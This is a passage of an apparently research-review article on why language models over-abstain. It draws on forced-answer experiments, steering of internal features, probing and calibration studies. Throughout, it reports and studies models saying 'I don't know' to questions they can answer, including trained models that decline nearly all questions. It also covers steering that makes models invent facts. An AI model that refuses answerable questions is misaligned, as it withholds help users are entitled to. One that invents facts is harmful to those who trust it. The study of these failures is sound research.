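*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gives both halves of the account for GPT-4o, a model of 2024. The experiment turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* does the same for three small commercial models that were current in 2026. One of its tests, FLD, consists of logic puzzles in which the model judges whether a conclusion is true or false, so having the answer there means being able to work it out. The table applies the formulas above to their published accuracies:

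| Model and test | Abstained | Right among answered | Right among abstained, when forced | Extra right answers per 100 questions | Extra wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, four options | 57% | 69% | ≈60% | 34 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, true/false | 42% | 92% | ≈60% | 25 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, true/false | 69% | 76% | ≈56% | 39 | 31 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, true/false | 39% | 88% | ≈58% | 22 | 16 |

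At first sight, these models have the right answer far more often than Llama-3-8B did. But they choose from a short list, so they can be right by luck. If a model guesses correctly with probability $g$ whenever it doesn't know, and its accuracy on abstained questions is $F$, the share it actually knows is

$$\frac{F-g}{1-g}$$

For the true/false puzzles, $g$ is 0.5, and the share falls to between 12% and 20%. The direct rerun mentioned in the introduction, in which the models got about 66% right across FLD and a second set of puzzles, gives a higher share, 32%. The rerun gives the better estimate because subtraction assumes that nothing changed on the other questions.

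Blind guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so the formula implies that GPT-4o knew the answers to about 46% of the questions it abstained on. That estimate is probably too high, because some wrong options were easy to rule out. For example, one question asked who received an engineering award in 2010, and one of the four options was "Golden Gate". If GPT-4o could typically eliminate two options, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the estimate would fall to about 19%.

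GPT-4o's 60% is approximate. The published totals show only that it is at least 36%, which would be the figure if GPT-4o had answered all the other questions correctly in the run without abstention. That is unlikely, because GPT-4o's original answer remained its top choice among the four real options on 82% of the questions when the option to abstain was added.

To judge whether the model should have answered, we compare the uncorrected 60% with the abstention threshold, because a right answer earns the same score whether the model knew it or guessed. If a wrong answer loses one point, forcing GPT-4o to answer gains 34 points and loses 23 per 100 questions. If a wrong answer loses three points, the loss is 69. The larger penalty is closer to the prompt in this experiment, which included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option and added that it was "better to be safe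 than sorry".

### Open questions

Without a list of options, a model is much less likely to guess correctly by luck, and forced answers are right much less often. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, on questions for which the model first searched for documents. It was right on 54% of the questions it chose to answer and on 11% of the others when forced to answer. The model had been trained to reply "unknown" when the documents did not contain the answer, so the results reflect how well it judged its evidence more than what it had memorised. Answers also had to match the reference exactly to count as correct, so both figures are somewhat too low.

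How one forces the answer also matters. Some prompts in *I-CALM* (2026) have the model add a best guess straight after "I don't know". Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, instead kept the original prompt and blocked the abstention. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which they had trained by reinforcement learning to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". When a model abstained, they lowered the score of the reply's first token enough that the model could no longer choose it, then ran the question again. If the model abstained again in different words, they blocked the first token of that reply too, for up to five rounds.

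They also asked the untrained models the same questions, which shows whether training had destroyed the answers or only suppressed them:

| Who graded the answers in training | Abstained | Abstained questions right when forced | Same questions, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer key | 40% | 22.5% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24% | 17.2% | 16.3% |
| A small model with a strict cut-off | 59% | 34.9% | 38.0% |

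In training, a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention half a point and a wrong answer nothing, so abstaining had the higher expected score when a model's chance of being right was below 0.5. On average, all three groups of models were right to abstain, including the group with the strict grader.

Training did little damage to the answers in the runs in the table. The table leaves out four runs with the answer key in which Qwen2.5-7B said "I don't know" to at least 95% of the questions. When forced to answer, it got 4.4% right, compared with 26.0% before training, and 45% of its forced attempts ended without any answer. A low forced score can therefore mean that training has broken the model's ability to answer, and detecting this requires a comparison with the model before training.

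Even if a model's average accuracy on the questions it abstains from is below the threshold for answering, its chance of being right may be above the threshold on many of them. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a model is right on 35% of its abstained questions. It may have a 35% chance on each question, in which case it should abstain on all of them. Or it may be certain to get 35 out of 100 right and the other 65 wrong, in which case it should have answered the 35. One forced answer per question cannot distinguish these cases, so we need repeated samples, a measure of confidence, or a group of similar questions.

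Yue and Vance asked Llama-3.1-8B for 270 capitals of former states. Before training, it answered 187 correctly, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia. After training with strict graders, it replied "I don't know" to at least 89% of those 187. When they blocked that reply, it was right on 95% of the questions it had not answered, and Qwen2.5-7B was right on 90%.

These percentages cover only capitals that the models had answered correctly before training, so they overstate how often a model that abstains on a former state has the right answer. But even if Llama-3.1-8B got the other 83 capitals wrong, it would be right on about two-thirds of the whole category when forced to answer. That is well above the threshold of 0.5, so always answering questions about former states would have scored higher than abstaining on them.

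## What happens inside a model when it says "I don't know"?

When forced to answer, Llama-3.1-8B could name many of the former capitals it had abstained on, but this didn't show why it had abstained. To find out what causes abstention, researchers use *steering*, in which they change a model's hidden states while it runs and see whether it starts or stops abstaining. They have found two kinds of signal that affect abstention, one that tracks whether the model recognises the name in a question and another that tracks how likely it is to answer correctly.

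### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognises a person or thing named in its input. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had two of Google's Gemma 2 models complete sentences about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the entities in between, where over-abstention seems most likely.

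They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a separate network that learns a long list of directions $d_j$ and rewrites each hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

The vector $b$ is the same for every input. The directions are called *latents*, and most have an activation $a_j$ of zero on any given token. Many latents have a recognisable meaning, because they are active only on text about a particular subject.

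Ferrando and colleagues scored each latent by the share of unknown entities on which it was active minus the share of known ones. They wanted a signal that worked for all four types of entity, so they picked the latent whose lowest score across the types was highest. In Gemma 2 2B, this latent is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". They used the same method in reverse to find a second latent, which is active on the real versions of these names.

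To steer with a latent, one adds a multiple of its direction to the hidden state:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, d_j$$

Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. Out of 100 questions about unknown entities, the model abstained on some without steering and on nearly all when steered with the unknown-entity latent. The same steering made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent reduced abstentions only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. When they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-entity direction, abstentions fell sharply. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B were similar but weaker.

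These latents came from an autoencoder trained on the base model, which has been pretrained but not trained to chat. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training gave an existing familiarity signal a new use.

The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. Components called *attention heads* move information between token positions. When Gemma processes a question about a basketball player, early heads gather the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads fetch an attribute from there, such as the player's team, and carry it to the position where the answer begins. These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent lowered their attention even for known names, and steering with the known-entity latent raised it. A weak familiarity signal could therefore make a model more likely to abstain and also keep the fact from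 reaching the position where the answer begins.

### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which appeared on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, they drew maps of the internal features that contributed to a single output token. Features are similar to latents. One map covers the question of which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model does not recognise. Another covers the same question about Michael Jordan. Together they suggest the following steps:

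1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features. The model therefore begins with a push towards declining, whatever the question is.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which add to this push. They too seem to be on by default.
3. The word "sport" activates features that push the model to name a sport. For Batkin, the push towards declining is stronger, and the reply begins with an apology.
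4. For Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

On this account, a model abstains by default and answers only when something it recognises turns that default off, so it doesn't need to detect its own ignorance. The default is specific to the chat format. Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the same model continued with "pickleball".

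Lindsey and colleagues tested these steps by changing the features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question. Most of the changes also had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

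The model's default of declining to answer can be switched off by mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name, and they inhibited the features for declining. Substantially weakening the "known answer" features made the model decline.

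Over-abstention could be the mirror image of this error, with a stored answer behind a name that is not familiar enough. A simplified model shows how. Let $D$ be the default push towards declining, $F$ the familiarity signal that counteracts it, and $S$ the push that the stored fact gives to the right answer. The model abstains when

$$D - F > S$$

Suppose $D$ is 5 and $S$ is 3. With a famous name, $F$ might be 4, and the model answers because $D - F = 1$, which is less than $S$. With an obscure name, $F$ might be 1, and the model abstains because $D - F = 4$, which is more than $S$. The fact is equally strong in both cases. If we block the abstention, the model gives the right answer.

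The attention results of Ferrando and colleagues, however, suggest that $S$ depends on $F$. If low familiarity keeps the later heads from fetching the fact, the answer forced by blocking "I don't know" will be a guess. Forced answers can therefore miss facts that the model stores but fails to retrieve. Their accuracy still gives a rough way to tell whether the model retrieved the fact or only stored it. Most forced answers about the former capitals were right, so retrieval must have been working there.

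### Does the model use these signals?

Steering shows that a model responds to a change in its hidden states, but not that it relies on the same signal when it isn't being steered. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, which can push a latent far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) repeats the experiment with more realistic values.

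With the original method, they raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. They then changed the unknown-entity latent only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Setting it to the extreme value reached by the original method raised abstention by 12 points. The same kind of change to a direction for refusing instructions, at natural values, raised refusals by 29 points, so their method can detect effects in that range.

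Another experiment by Che and Li bears on whether low familiarity can hide a stored answer. They asked about the same entity by a common name and a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. Across 500 such pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name, so it stored some facts that it failed to produce when given the rare one. Copying the whole hidden state from the last token of the common name into the question with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the value of the known-entity latent did not raise it. Something in the hidden state at that token therefore makes the fact available, but this latent alone is not enough. Since the experiment measured accuracy, the model may have answered the rare-name questions wrongly rather than abstained.

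A single latent may be too narrow to capture familiarity. Che and Li therefore also took the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities, which gives one direction that can draw on many latents. They paired each question about a known entity with a question of the same type about an unknown one, and copied the value of the signal from one to the other. The effect of giving a known name an unfamiliar value is

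$$\frac{\text{abstention on known names after copying} - \text{abstention on known names before}}{\text{abstention on unknown names} - \text{abstention on known names}}$$

where both terms in the denominator are the model's ordinary rates. A result of 100% means that the copied value alone makes the model abstain as often as it does on unknown names. The last column of the table reports the reverse, which is how much of the difference disappears when unknown names get a familiar value.

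| Signal | Model | Unfamiliar value given to known names | Familiar value given to unknown names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Difference of averages | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Difference of averages | Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four single-latent results is statistically distinguishable from zero. The result for Llama in the third column is much larger. Copying the unfamiliar value raised Llama's abstention on known entities by about 40 points, compared with its normal gap of about 45 points between unknown and known entities. Because these values came from real questions, this is the best evidence so far that low familiarity can cause a model to abstain on things it knows about.

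The reverse copy had little effect in Llama, which still abstained on questions about unknown entities after their names received a familiar value. Something else may also trigger abstention, or later layers may compensate for the change. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Che and Li also changed the hidden states at an earlier layer and then restored only this direction at a later point in the model. This reversed 26% of the earlier change's effect on abstention in Llama and 9% in Gemma, so most of the effect seems not to depend on this direction.

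### Where abstentions fall on the correctness direction

A model can recognise a name and still not know the fact in question, as the Karpathy example shows. The correctness direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues is closer to what a model would need for a good decision, because it separates questions by whether the model went on to answer them correctly. They measure a question's score from $\mu$, the midpoint between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, and $w$ is again the difference between those averages:

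$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A positive score means that the hidden state is closer to the average for correctly answered questions than to the average for the others.

To test the score, they used a measure called AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right has a higher score than a randomly chosen one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They computed each direction from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and applied it to other sets without adjustment:

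| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Countries of cities | Simple sums | Word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

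On a fifth new set, about Olympic gold medals, the direction was less useful, scoring 0.77 for the largest Llama and 0.59 for Qwen. On TriviaQA itself, a classifier given only the question text often did slightly better than the direction, but it transferred less well to most of the other sets.

The direction also generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. Large models can do better, at least on easy material. For simple sums, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence reached 0.91 and beat the direction.

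Arithmetic alone cannot explain why the trivia direction fails on GSM8K, since the direction works well for simple sums. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed a direction from GSM8K questions instead, it predicted success on GSM8K reasonably well, so the model does appear to have an advance signal for word problems. The directions from their smaller sets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that some of them capture cues specific to one kind of question. If a model used its trivia direction to decide when to abstain, it would make poor decisions about word problems.

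Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, even though the prompt urged them to answer in a set format. These questions scored towards the low end of the direction, below the ones the models answered incorrectly. For example, Mistral 7B abstained when asked for the birth year of a German royal named Victoria, a question with one of its lowest scores. The birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which it gave correctly, were at the high end.

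The models abstained mainly where the same hidden states predicted failure, which counts against the idea that models usually abstain despite an internal signal that they will be right. If they did, their abstentions should have high scores, or at least be spread evenly along the direction.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction, which weakens the evidence. The shared label does not by itself explain why abstentions scored even lower than wrong answers. But if hidden states before an abstention differ consistently from the rest, including them would tilt the direction away from them and lower their scores. It would be better to compute the direction without abstentions and then score them. Ferrando and colleagues excluded abstentions in the chat version of Gemma 2B and found a latent that separated right answers from wrong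 ones with an AUROC of 0.73, but they did not then test it on the abstentions. The latent is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

The other weakness is that the prompt pressed the models to answer, so they may have abstained only when they were least likely to be right. With a prompt that offers "unsure" as an acceptable reply, like the one Tao and colleagues used, models could also abstain on questions with middling or high scores.

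### Does confidence cause abstention?

A low score before an abstention might cause it or merely accompany it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this in Gemma 3 27B, which is much larger than the Gemma models above. For each multiple-choice question, the margin is the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. The difference between high-margin and low-margin hidden states gives a steering vector.

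The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and this fell almost linearly to 7.0% when it was steered most strongly towards high confidence. Steering towards high confidence also raised the model's confidence in the real answers as it lowered its confidence in abstaining.

This is strong evidence that the model's internal state influences its abstentions. But the margin already includes the model's inclination to abstain, so questions with a high margin are largely those it was going to answer. The vector may therefore represent the decision itself rather than an estimate of success that leads to the decision. Some of the trade-off between the options may also be automatic, because probabilities have to sum to 1. To separate the decision from the estimate, one could build the vector only from questions the model answered, comparing right answers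 with wrong ones, and check whether it still changes abstention. Copying values from real questions, as Che and Li did, would show whether changes of ordinary size are enough to affect abstention.

A change in the abstention rate also doesn't show whether the model abstains on the right questions. Steering towards high confidence lowered the rate from 66.5% to 7.0%, but this could be because the model gave answers it already had or because it guessed. Measuring over-abstention requires knowing how many of the extra answers are correct.

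### Answerable questions that the model may not know

One result seems to contradict the correctness direction. It comes from SelfAware, a set of questions that includes 2,338 answerable ones, many from trivia collections, and 1,031 that nobody can answer, such as predictions about the future. An exploratory analysis of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B found the direction that separates these two groups at layer 15 and measured each question's position along it. Positive numbers mean answerable:

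| | The model abstains | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable** | 641 questions, mean +1.56 | 1,696 questions, mean +1.43 |
| **Unanswerable** | 252 questions, mean −1.47 | 780 questions, mean −1.82 |

The model abstained on 27% of the answerable questions. On average, its hidden states indicated that these questions were slightly *more* answerable than the ones it answered. This could look as if the model encodes that it can answer but says "I don't know" anyway.

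But this direction tracks whether a question is answerable, not whether this particular model knows the answer. An obscure trivia question can score high on this direction and low on the correctness direction. The two results are therefore compatible, because the model can encode both that a question has an answer and that the model is unlikely to answer it correctly.

The difference between +1.56 and +1.43 is small compared with the spread within each group, which is about 1. If the positions follow bell curves, a randomly chosen abstained question would lie above a randomly chosen answered one only about 54% of the time. Among answerable questions, then, the position barely predicts whether the model will abstain.

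The lower row is harder to explain. The model answered three-quarters of the unanswerable questions, and on average these lay further towards the unanswerable end than the ones it declined. A separate probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy (giving both groups equal weight), so the model encoded the information but seems to have made little use of it. Some of the unanswerable questions involve opinions or hypothetical cases, which may invite discussion rather than an "I don't know".

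The analysis covers one model and did not intervene on its hidden states. A 3-billion-parameter model judged which replies were abstentions, and the only check on its judgments was a reading of 15 examples. The studied model was not forced to answer the 641 questions, so 27% is not a rate of over-abstention. To find that rate, one could block the abstentions, grade the resulting answers, and compare the grades with each question's score on the correctness direction.

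### Declining for other reasons

Models also decline for reasons other than lack of knowledge, and the different kinds of refusal share some machinery. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used 213 sets of four contrasting questions to compare refusing harmful requests with abstaining for lack of knowledge. They found a direction common to both. Safety signals carry over to abstention more strongly than abstention signals carry over to safety refusals, and the two differ mainly in the upper layers. The researchers propose that a model first commits to declining and then specifies the reason.

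If that is right, the reason a model gives for abstaining may be a poor guide to what made it abstain. That would fit the results on the logic puzzles, where models wrongly attributed nearly all their abstentions to the puzzles being unanswerable.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to ambiguous questions, mainly using the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. For missing knowledge, they paired ordinary questions with copies that differed only in having a fictional name in place of a real one. They made similar pairs by swapping in phrases that make a request harmful or a question ambiguous, then computed a direction for each of the three categories from 64 pairs. Adding any of these directions in the middle layers could make the model decline more questions that it should have answered.

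The directions for missing knowledge and for harm have a cosine similarity of 0.19, where 1 would mean identical and 0 would mean at right angles. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically differ from 0 by only about 0.02, so these two do overlap, though they are mostly different. The overlap was enough to affect behaviour. In one example, the model said it did not recognise a fictional character, but after Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harm, it named an actress who does not exist. They warn that trying to reduce excessive abstention could likewise weaken a model's safety behaviour. They tested two small models and recorded only whether each reply was an abstention, not whether the answers were right.

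A model may also abstain because of the role it is playing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave the square root of 27 as 3√3, but when told that it was a preschool student, it said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. In a map of the model's features, those for a child speaking strengthened "I don't know", as did a feature for problems that are hard to solve. The difficulty feature wasn't enough to cause the abstention by itself, because it was also active when the model played a graduate student and answered correctly. The preschooler did answer when asked for the square root of 25, for which the difficulty feature was inactive. Strengthening that feature made the preschooler more likely to decline this question too.

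Anthropic presents this as a preliminary look at a single case, but it is a clear example of a model abstaining on a question it can answer. Neither an unfamiliar name nor low confidence is needed to explain it. The ordinary assistant is also a role the model learned in training, and a default tendency to decline is part of that role.

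## How much of the gap could be an artifact of measurement?

Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the square root of 27 when it isn't role-playing as a preschooler, so it can clearly work out the answer. Most evidence that models encode more than they output is less direct. Hits@k is the weakest, because it accepts three shared letters as a match. Probes are better evidence, but they can score well for reasons largely unrelated to whether the model encodes the answer.

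### Could the probe have learned the task by itself?

A probe is a trained classifier, so some of its success may come from its own training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that a flexible enough probe can learn any task from enough examples, provided the hidden states preserve the input. They check for this with a *control task*, which keeps the inputs but replaces the correct labels with random ones.

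Suppose we want a probe that detects whether a model knows a person, and we have ten questions about each of 200 people. For the control task, we toss a coin for each person to label all ten of their questions "known" or "unknown". We train the probe on nine questions per person and test it on the tenth. The hidden states can't contain the results of our coin tosses, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which name goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If our probe gets 90% on the real labels and 85% on the coin tosses, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 90% is weak evidence that the hidden states encode whether the model knows a person.

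Hewitt and Liang tried this with probes that read a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gave each word a random part of speech, so "dog" might always count as a verb.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The linear probe and the neural network probe are equally good at the real task, but the neural network could have done most of it by memorising. This is a reason to prefer linear probes, although even the linear probe got 71% of the random labels right.

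Selectivity is more a warning sign than a precise measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels used in control tasks can create a trivial task unlike language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method appeared to be the least selective probe on control tasks, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

The main results on factual knowledge have a simpler safeguard. Gekhman and colleagues kept the names in their training and test questions apart, so memorising names would not help on the test. The correctness direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also leaves little room for memorising, because it is only a difference between two averages, works with as few as 160 labelled questions, and carries over to other subjects. The objection still applies to probes trained and tested on questions about the same names.

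### Hard questions and obscure names

A probe may also read how hard a question is. One can guess that a model is more likely to know Einstein's birth year than that of a minor German royal without looking inside the model at all. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested how far such guesses go. They used a separate OpenAI model to turn the text of each question into 3,072 numbers, and trained a classifier on those numbers to predict whether the model under study would answer correctly. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, with both methods trained only on TriviaQA:

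| Test questions | Question text only | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Birth years | 0.630 | 0.722 |
| Countries of cities | 0.663 | 0.732 |
| Olympic medals | 0.623 | 0.680 |
| Simple sums | 0.528 | 0.858 |

Using the text alone also worked better on TriviaQA for four of the other five models; the exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A good score on one set of questions is therefore no evidence that a model has private information about its own knowledge.

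Since the probe transfers better, it must pick up something more general than the wording of trivia, but that could be how often a name appeared in the training data rather than whether the answer is correct. Either signal would carry over from trivia to birth years, so we could not tell them apart by transfer alone.

The comparison is uneven in both directions. The OpenAI model has its own knowledge of which names are famous, so the "text only" classifier has outside help. On the other hand, a difference of averages is a crude probe, because it ignores how widely the hidden states vary within each group. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied directions that correct for this:

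$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average hidden states of the two groups, $\Sigma$ describes the spread within the groups, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A very large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference of averages, and a smaller one corrects more for the spread. For detecting true statements and positive reviews, the best $\lambda$ reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. A corrected probe might therefore outperform the text classifier on TriviaQA.

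A stricter test measures how much the hidden states add to what the question already reveals. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, they raised the AUROC by about 0.05 over a baseline that included six features of the question. Under the paper's plan, which was fixed in advance, that result counted as unresolved. *Masked by Consensus* found a similarly small advantage, about 5%, for a model's own hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that if a test mixes easy questions with questions about events after the model's training ended, a probe for correctness can succeed by detecting recent dates. According to that paper, a baseline built from such features is the control that probing studies most often omit.

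The probe of Gekhman and colleagues ranks different answers to the same question, so question difficulty cannot explain its rankings. *Operational Proto-Introspection* reports a small comparison of this kind, with 73 pairs from 43 questions. Rankings based on the hidden states were correct for 74% of the pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline.

### Recall without truth

Models can also be wrong about famous people. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned about the name, and that this recall looks much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

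Cheang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions built from Wikidata. When an answer was wrong, they blocked attention from the name in the question and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error an *associated* hallucination, because the model had relied heavily on the name. They called the other errors *unassociated*, such as saying that Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has no information, was born in Portland. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

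They then tested how well various signals separate each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe detects unassociated errors very well, but page views do nearly as well without any access to the model. Page views and output probabilities are useless for detecting associated errors, and the probe is weak. Mistral's probe showed the same pattern, scoring 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones. Associated errors are rare for obscure subjects, but they make up about 29% of all errors for subjects in the top third of the popularity scale.

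Some of this difference is inevitable given how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They defined unassociated errors as those where the name had little influence, so a probe that detects little influence will find them. The researchers acknowledge this for measurements of attention. As a separate check, they disturbed the hidden states at the name and at the last token. This also had a strong effect on right answers and associated errors, and a weak effect on unassociated errors.

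Their probe reads the question before the model has written an answer. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also reads a candidate answer, and it could rank right answers above wrong ones for the same name, which partly addresses the objection. A score of 0.69 is also above chance, so hidden states do not reflect recall alone. But when a probe of the question gives a high score to one the model declined to answer, the model may have only a strong association, and its answer might be a wrong one such as "Chicago".

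Cheang and colleagues also show how this overlap can cause over-abstention. They trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. On new questions, it declined 82% of those with unassociated errors, 28% of those with associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. So among questions about names it recognised, the model was about as likely to decline those it had answered correctly as those it would get wrong. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new ones.

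### Better calibration

A probe can be more accurate than a model's answers because it uses a better cut-off, even if the model has no hidden knowledge. For example, a model answering yes-or-no questions might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 when yes is right and 0.6 when no is right. It would always answer "yes", so it would be right on only half of a balanced set. A probe trained on labelled examples would learn to answer "no" when the probability of "yes" is below 0.75, and would get every question right. But the model's output probabilities already contained all the information the probe used.

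Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, gave an early form of this objection. They compared answers and probes for two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions with two options each. For example, one model gave "yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe preferred "no". The probes were more accurate every time, but by very different amounts. For GPT-J:

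| Test | Model's answers (%) | Probe (%) | Both combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (BoolQ) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Factual claims (CREAK) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

If the models encoded the right answers but gave different ones, there should be many questions on which the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Only CREAK had many such cases, and there the probe also made many errors. On the other datasets, most disagreements arose where either the model or the probe had low confidence. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. Combining the model and the probe improved results on SciQ, which shows that each was right on some questions where the other was wrong.

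The comparison was also uneven, because the probes had been trained on labelled examples and the models had not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions, its answers beat the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed by 1.7 on BoolQ. Liu and colleagues also suspect that a better prompt would have changed the CREAK result substantially.

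Later work answers part of this objection. Rescaling cannot explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores. Sadeghi and Becker compared a probe with the *entropy* of the model's first answer token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They gave 4,000 factual questions to three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, let them answer "I don't know", and collected one greedy answer and five sampled ones per question. The models abstained on most questions.

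For some questions, a model's greedy reply was wrong or an abstention, but at least one sampled answer was right. In all three models, the probe identified these questions better than entropy did. The models' hidden states therefore held some information about reachable answers that entropy did not capture. But the probe was no better than entropy at distinguishing errors a model repeated consistently from errors it made only once or twice. Entropy is also only one way to measure uncertainty from a model's outputs. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests its probe against two others, agreement among sampled answers and P(True). In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, P(True) performed almost as well as the probe for Llama.

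A gap caused by poor calibration would still matter for abstention, because it would fit the miscalibrated-policy explanation.

### Information that the model may not use

A probe can detect information in a model's hidden states even when that information has no effect on what the model writes. To look for such a gap, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B a set of 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard that called for action. The model flagged only 65 of the 144 (45%), but a probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.98.

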